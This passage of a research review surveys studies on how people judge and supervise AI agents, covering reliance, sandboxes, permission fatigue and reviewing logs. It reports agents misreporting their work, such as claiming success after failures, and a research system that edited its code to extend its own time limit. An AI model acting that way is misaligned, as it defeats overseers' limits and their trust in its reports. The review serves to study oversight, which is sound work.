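Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran it, suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal reasoner would gain little from also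 using the human judgements.

Guo and colleagues' main results assume that an ideal reasoner could have predicted the recorded outcome of each case. This exaggerates people's losses by comparing them with a reasoner who has something close to hindsight, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

Researchers can also build a baseline into the experiment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which each clinician decided one randomly chosen case without the AI's advice. The researchers also simulated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI.

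### When the unknown is the objective

These methods work for advice that is right or wrong for everyone, but whether an agent is aligned depends on who is judging it. Experimenters must therefore score each decision by the participant's own reward function, which they can either assign, as in the gem experiments, or measure beforehand.

The benchmark also has to depend on what people could have learned from watching. Suppose the participants in X and Y had seen each agent make one choice between A and C. An aligned agent takes A 88% of the time and a misaligned one 12%, so the best policy is to follow every agent that took A. Participants using this policy would follow 44 aligned agents and 6 misaligned ones, and earn 380 points instead of 500. Y's 250 points are then about two-thirds of what the best policy would earn. If participants had seen each agent only in levels with a single gem,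 even an ideal reasoner would have earned nothing, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for following the wrong agents.

An AI that is right 80% of the time makes mistakes scattered across many cases, but an agent's objective usually stays the same from case to case. Someone who misjudges an agent's objective and follows the agent 20 times has made one misjudgement, and a study that counts it as 20 will look more precise than it is. Researchers therefore need many agents as well as many decisions.

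Studies also need cases where the objectives conflict. The aligned and misaligned agents should be equally competent, because otherwise people could get a good discrimination score just by avoiding clumsy agents.

### When there is no right answer

Many choices, such as which of two defensible statistical methods to use, have no correct answer to score against. Researchers can still randomly assign which option an agent favours (its lean) and measure how much this changes people's choices, as in the trial with causal-inference practitioners.

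Without randomisation, researchers can easily mistake agreement for influence. Suppose 80% of analysts prefer method A and an agent always recommends it. Even if they all ignore the agent, they will agree with it 80% of the time. If a coin flip decides which method the agent leans towards, and the analysts still ignore it, 80% will choose A under either lean. The measured effect is the difference between those two percentages, so it will be zero. When people choose an amount of money or another number, researchers can compare the average choice under each lean.

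Researchers can assign the agent's lean once per person or anew for each decision. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists both designs, among others. Assigning the lean for each decision gives more comparisons per participant, but an argument from one case may carry over to the next, and an agent that keeps changing its preferences may seem odd. A constant lean is closer to how an agent with an objective of its own would behave.

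The effect shows how much an agent influences people, but not whether they resist the agents they should resist. To measure resistance, researchers also need to know what people wanted beforehand. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants said which way they were leaning before they chose. In the control group, those leaning towards a higher choice chose significantly higher in 29 of 30 tasks.

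Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who lean towards A choose it without advice, 95% choose it with an agent that favours A, and 40% choose it with an agent that favours B. The agent that favours A changed only 5 choices in 100, so the 95% isn't evidence of strong reliance on it. The agent that favours B changed 50 in 100, though not necessarily for the worse.

### Advisers that shared people's priorities

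A few studies have compared how aligned an agent seems with how aligned it is. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), students at the University of Michigan searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, an automated adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. The right choice depended on how much a participant valued health compared with time.

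Everyone completed three missions, each with a different adviser. One assumed that the participant shared its priorities. Another estimated the participant's priorities from their choices but kept pursuing its own. The adaptive adviser estimated them and adopted them. These are the averages from the second of two experiments, which had 24 participants:

| | Assumed shared priorities | Learned but kept its own | Adopted the participant's |
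|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust did increase with alignment here, and participants accepted far more recommendations from the adaptive adviser. But their performance, weighted by the priorities they had stated, did not improve significantly. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which discusses the same participants, offers another explanation. People usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same way with all three advisers. The adaptive one just recommended what they were going to do anyway. If so, many of the extra acceptances weren't reliance. To avoid counting such agreement as reliance, Guo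 and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree.

In the first experiment, with 30 participants, the three advisers started from a good estimate of a typical student's priorities. Average trust in each was between 0.71 and 0.73, presumably because there was little misalignment to notice. Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable.

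Simulations in the 2024 chapter show how trust could become a poor indicator of alignment. When few sites held a gunman, simulated people kept trusting a misaligned adviser because its advice rarely led to harm. They also lost trust in an aligned but very cautious adviser because they judged it by outcomes. If only 30% of sites are dangerous, an adviser that always recommends protection will seem to have wasted time at the other 70%. The researchers built this way of judging into the simulated people, so real people may be more forgiving.

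### Agents that people helped to build

People might judge an agent's alignment better if they helped design the agent. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tested this with 12 people in Britain. Each completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview, they corrected the description and compared their answers to questions about household energy with those of an agent based on it. They refined the agent where its answers differed too much from their own.

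Ten of the 12 participants later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat, and one strongly disagreed. Fell then compared the participants' answers to new scenarios with answers their agents had given independently. Some agents always took the same side as their participant, while others almost always took a different one.

The mismatches were systematic. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and they gave strong answers more often. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents discussed the benefits for the grid. The agents also resembled each other more than the people did, and they matched people best on questions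 where people mostly agreed with each other, which no participant could have noticed from their own agent alone.

The interviews may have encouraged too much trust. When an agent gave a bad answer, the participant could help fix it, so most people had seen it do well by the end. Fell also suggests that people mistake general statements for personal ones and become attached to things they helped to make. Some participants moved towards the agent's view. One wanted to tie cheaper energy for poorer households to the time of day, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard to change their routines, and the participant said the agent had captured everything they would want.

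But as Fell acknowledges, people's views on unfamiliar topics shift, so their answers in the later survey aren't a fixed truth either. Asking everyone the same questions twice would show how closely people match their own earlier answers, and no agent can fairly be expected to do much better. All 12 participants also helped to design their agents, so we don't know whether people who hadn't helped would have trusted the agents less. The participants' ratings may also have been accurate for the questions they had seen the agent answer, which didn't include car charging.

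### Warnings that mostly reduce reliance

A warning or a different way of presenting advice might help people avoid following the wrong agents. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such interventions in a randomised experiment with 400 participants. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and randomly chose which to show.

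One group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice. Another saw the model's least certain words highlighted. A third got advice that left them to work out the final answer, and a control group got ordinary advice.

The interventions reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more of the good advice. Similarly, if a warning made Group X reject ten more agents of each kind, the group would follow 25% fewer misaligned agents, but its discrimination would still be 0.1 and it would still earn 50 points.

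The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Leaving out the final answer helped people stick to their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think less of the advice. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had decided correctly, so asking how sure they were wouldn't have revealed these mistakes.

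Results from other studies are similarly mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Blanchard and colleagues find specific information more promising than general warnings. In one study they cite, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. The equivalent for the shop owner would be a description of where an agent's objective conflicts with hers.

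## Supervising deployed agents

Suppose the shop owner has chosen between her two demonstrators, and the agent she picked is now moving her database. She has to keep deciding whether to let it continue.

Supervising a deployed agent is harder than the task in the gem experiments. Participants watched complete recordings of a few moves, whereas a deployed agent may take hundreds of steps, few of which reveal its objective. Huang and colleagues' finding about critical states should therefore also hold for long logs, and matter more there, if someone picks out the right steps.

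The gem players also saw two agents with different tastes side by side. The shop owner has only one, so she has to decide whether its values are close enough to her own, and skill at comparing two agents may not help her much with that. Like the players, she will probably expect the agent to choose as she would, and this expectation may be even stronger without a second agent to show her that another choice was possible.

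The players knew what each gem was worth to them, while overseers sometimes change their minds about what they want halfway through a task. The players also watched behaviour, whereas the shop owner will mostly read the agent's own account of what it did, which makes her more like somebody taking advice. The results on advisers with concealed objectives, and on analysts who adopted their agent's arguments, are probably a better guide to her situation than the results on copying. All of this is inference, since nobody seems to have tested the same people in both situations.

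Studies of supervision are recent and mostly small. They suggest that supervisors set limits before the run, check what the agent did and not just its summary, and focus on the steps where a misaligned agent would act differently from an aligned one. They also suggest comparing the result with an independent source and reassessing the agent when the model changes.

### Setting limits before the run

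Experienced users do much of their supervising before an agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents and found that they oversaw the agents in four ways. The developers set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result.

The best evidence that early work helps comes from *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A computer-use agent operates websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. In the study, 48 participants supervised one on live web pages under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The agent took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies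 didn't improve people's success at stopping such actions, once visible, to the same degree. Participants reported that whether they stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like one that needed their judgement.

An overseer can approve an agent's actions one by one instead of agreeing on a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans.

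The 97% proves little by itself, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command that never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, although hasty testers may also have clicked through more requests before the dangerous one appeared. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

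Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, so we can't work out how well either told dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve requests in general, their discrimination was only about 0.11.

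*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer as someone who gets tired, and concludes that a system can become less safe if it refers too many decisions to that person for approval. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

A limit that software enforces works as well on the agent's thousandth action as on its first, and nobody has to guess the agent's objective. If the shop owner gives the agent a copy of her database and no permission to touch the original, it can't delete the original, even if it is misaligned or makes a mistake. Developers often do this with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can't reach anything important. The drawback, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, is that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

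The agent must also be unable to change the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system that Sakana AI built to automate scientific research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Few limits will cover every situation, so the agent will sometimes have a good reason to ask for more permissions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' complaints about agents from Reddit, recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of approving individual actions. The shop owner's agent would then ask her for access to her payment records, but it wouldn't check with her every time it opened a file. The proposal seems sensible but still needs to be tested.

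### Looking at actions instead of summaries

When a run ends, the easiest thing to read is the agent's own report. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, checked such reports against the results of 361 computer tasks. Their agent was good at the work and scored above the human reference level. These are the counts:

| | Agent claimed success | Agent made no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 267 | 23 |
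| Task failed | 64 | 7 |

The agent claimed success after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, which gives the claim a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Most of these claims were true because most tasks succeeded. Someone who knows that the agent succeeds 80.3% of the time should raise her estimate to 80.7% when it reports success. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the agent never used its option to declare failure.

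Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was deceiving anyone on purpose. The failures were also failures to complete a task, so they are evidence of the agent's competence rather than its objectives. But a misaligned agent would have at least as much reason to report that all was well, so its report would be no more useful.

Reports from other agents are somewhat more informative. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents repeatedly extended their own earlier work. They reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed, a ratio of 1.4. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that the rate of false success claims ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model, and that these claims were more common on easier tasks.

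A report can also describe a change accurately but be wrong about its effect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had changed the default, but the page still requested 100 results, so the new default didn't apply.

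An agent's reasoning and the length of its run give better clues that it is failing. In Kumar and colleagues' tasks, 83% of failed runs contained remarks such as "not working" or "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning, compared with 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. An automatic alarm built from signals like these caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and with few warning signs. When the alarm was used to bring in a stronger model, that model rescued 23 of 70 failures. Once a run had ended, the amount of text the agent had produced indicated failure nearly as well as the full set of signals, so an overseer without such a tool could still be suspicious of a run that takes far longer than usual.

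But reading an agent's actions is hard work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. Someone who had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site saw that one of the six was missing and decided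 that five was probably good enough.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants realised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

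For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked every item to the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of which were wrong. They used the standard display for four runs and the new interface for the other four.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
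| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With so few participants, the saving in time could be due to chance, and the rise in false confidence only just exceeds what chance would explain.

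The false confidence may have arisen partly because the checklist followed the agent's reasoning, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. The new interface was easier to read than the log, but it was partly another summary of the agent's beliefs. There is therefore strong evidence against trusting summaries, but much weaker evidence that people do well by reading actions instead.

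### Where to spend attention

People who supervise an agent tend to look only at the parts of a page it is using. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A typical example is a pre-ticked box for agreeing to share the visitor's data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. The 22 participants did half the tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other half. They could pause a recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed.

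People generally avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, averaging 85% and 72% across all tasks. According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows higher avoidance in 10, no change in 4 and lower avoidance in 2.

Some of that gain came from the agent itself. When tested without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other 5. Participants supervising it avoided the first 11 about 98% of the time, but avoided the other 5 only 54% of the time. Those five were also the hardest for people working alone, who avoided them 33% of the time. Supervision was therefore an improvement, but human decisions were still the main source of failure.

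People noticed manipulation less often when supervising an agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or tab that the agent had selected, and 13 said they had to guess why it made its choices. Many avoided a dark pattern by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. People can do this without identifying the problem, but they won't stop an agent whose harmful action looks normal.

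Two other agents in the study noticed a ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked, since the task didn't require unticking it. An agent that aimed to protect the user's privacy would have made the extra click. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well untick the box, but an overseer should still be able to learn most about an agent's objectives when protecting her interests takes the agent extra effort or conflicts with another objective it might have.

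The shop owner might check which records the agent dropped as duplicates, which storage plan it chose and what it did when a backup failed. Some of these choices may not appear in the agent's report. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for automatic monitors that search long runs for such choices, including assumptions the agent made to fill gaps in its instructions. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions listed, and some found errors that way.

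The reasoning behind this step is strong, but no experiment seems to have compared overseers who concentrate on points where objectives conflict with overseers who spread their attention evenly. The closest is the highway study with critical states, but both drivers in that study had the same objective.

### Comparing the result with an independent source

An agent can check its own work and still miss a mistake if the check rests on the same wrong assumption as the work. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Runs that succeeded differed from runs that failed at the same steps mainly in what they compared their work with, such as an independent reference instead of the agent's own expectations.

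Even checking the result of a change can make a large difference. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that carried over experience from an out-of-date version of a tool. In one set of 350 runs, 281 agents first tried to make a change the old way without looking up the current one. Among these, 94 of the 97 agents that read the result back afterwards succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that didn't read it back failed. The agents chose whether to check, so more careful agents may account for part of the difference. But an agent can't easily fix an error it hasn't seen, and in one condition 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the change had gone through.

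For an independent source, the shop owner could count the orders in both databases, look up a few old invoices herself, or try restoring the backup. These checks take little effort and don't depend on anything the agent has written. Another AI is a less certain source. A second copy of the same model may share the first one's assumptions, and perhaps its objective. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges took long and complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had failed.

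The evidence for this step comes from agents checking other agents' work. It probably applies to people too, although in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants missed 22 of 48 errors even though they could search the web freely. They often confirmed something easy to check, such as the arithmetic, when the error was elsewhere. Counting the orders tests only the agent's competence, so the shop owner still has to look at the bill to find out whether the agent was working for the storage firm.

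### Judging afresh after an update

If the company replaces the model behind the agent, the shop owner should give less weight to what she saw of the old version. She could save a few revealing tasks and run them again after each update. The computational biology laboratory in Passi and Singh's fieldwork does something similar, turning ordinary research work, such as running an analysis or updating a results file, into tasks it can repeat across different agents, versions and prompts. The team examines the outputs, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. It has found results that looked complete but came from a shortcut or misaligned data.

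Nobody seems to have measured how much people's trust in an old version carries over to a new one, or whether repeating the same tasks after an update corrects it. This practice also depends on knowing that an update has happened, which a provider may not announce. Repeating the same tasks too often could also be a problem, because a later model might recognise them.

An agent's environment can also change. The agents in *Experience Rot* failed because their experience was out of date after a tool changed, so a new version of the database software would be another reason for the shop owner to repeat her tests.

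### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

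These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that moves a small shop's order records probably falls outside both groups.

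People can know about automation bias without noticing it in themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. The participants could describe how their oversight had slackened, but may not have recognised it at the time. A warning in a training course may therefore do little when somebody's attention slips. Participants studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues grew more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, so an overseer can't rely on feeling unsure when she has missed an error.

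### Whether one person can do it alone

Passi and Singh argue that oversight can't rest on the individual user. A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to pursue that goal, and errors can occur both when the agent plans and when it carries out the plan. To step in at the right time, the user has to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button isn't enough if she can't tell when to press it. The agent's builders determine most of what she can see and control, and her employer determines whether she has the time and authority to act. Without these, she may be blamed for a failure she couldn't have prevented.

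They also think better agents could be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent when failures are rare. They propose sharing the responsibility. Builders should make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and organisations should provide training, independent review and access to records after an incident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes a similar position and lists possible supports. One is to let the agent finish a meaningful unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the person can judge related actions at once.

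The supervision studies support the first half of this argument fairly well. People missed nearly half of the errors in finished runs, and most testers approved a dangerous command. There is less evidence for the second half, because fieldwork in one laboratory can show how oversight fails but not how much a better division of responsibility would help. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with 17 developers, so the two works aren't fully independent.

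Users still have a role in reviewing agents that other people can't easily take over, because whether an agent is aligned depends on the person it works for. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study disagreed with assumptions the agent had made and would have changed them to suit their own purposes. In Tang and colleagues' study, 70% of people working alone noticed and removed a duplicate item that a shop had slipped into their cart. One of the agents saw the duplicate but went on to the checkout. Even Anthropic, which argues that its classifier is safer than the usual practice of clicking to approve each action, advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

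Shared responsibility also works only if the other parties want what the user wants. A company's classifier may be very good at blocking commands that would destroy files, which nearly everyone wants to prevent. But an operator that had told its agent to recommend the company's own storage plans would have no reason to block those recommendations. The shop owner would have to notice them herself, or pay somebody who doesn't work for the operator to look.
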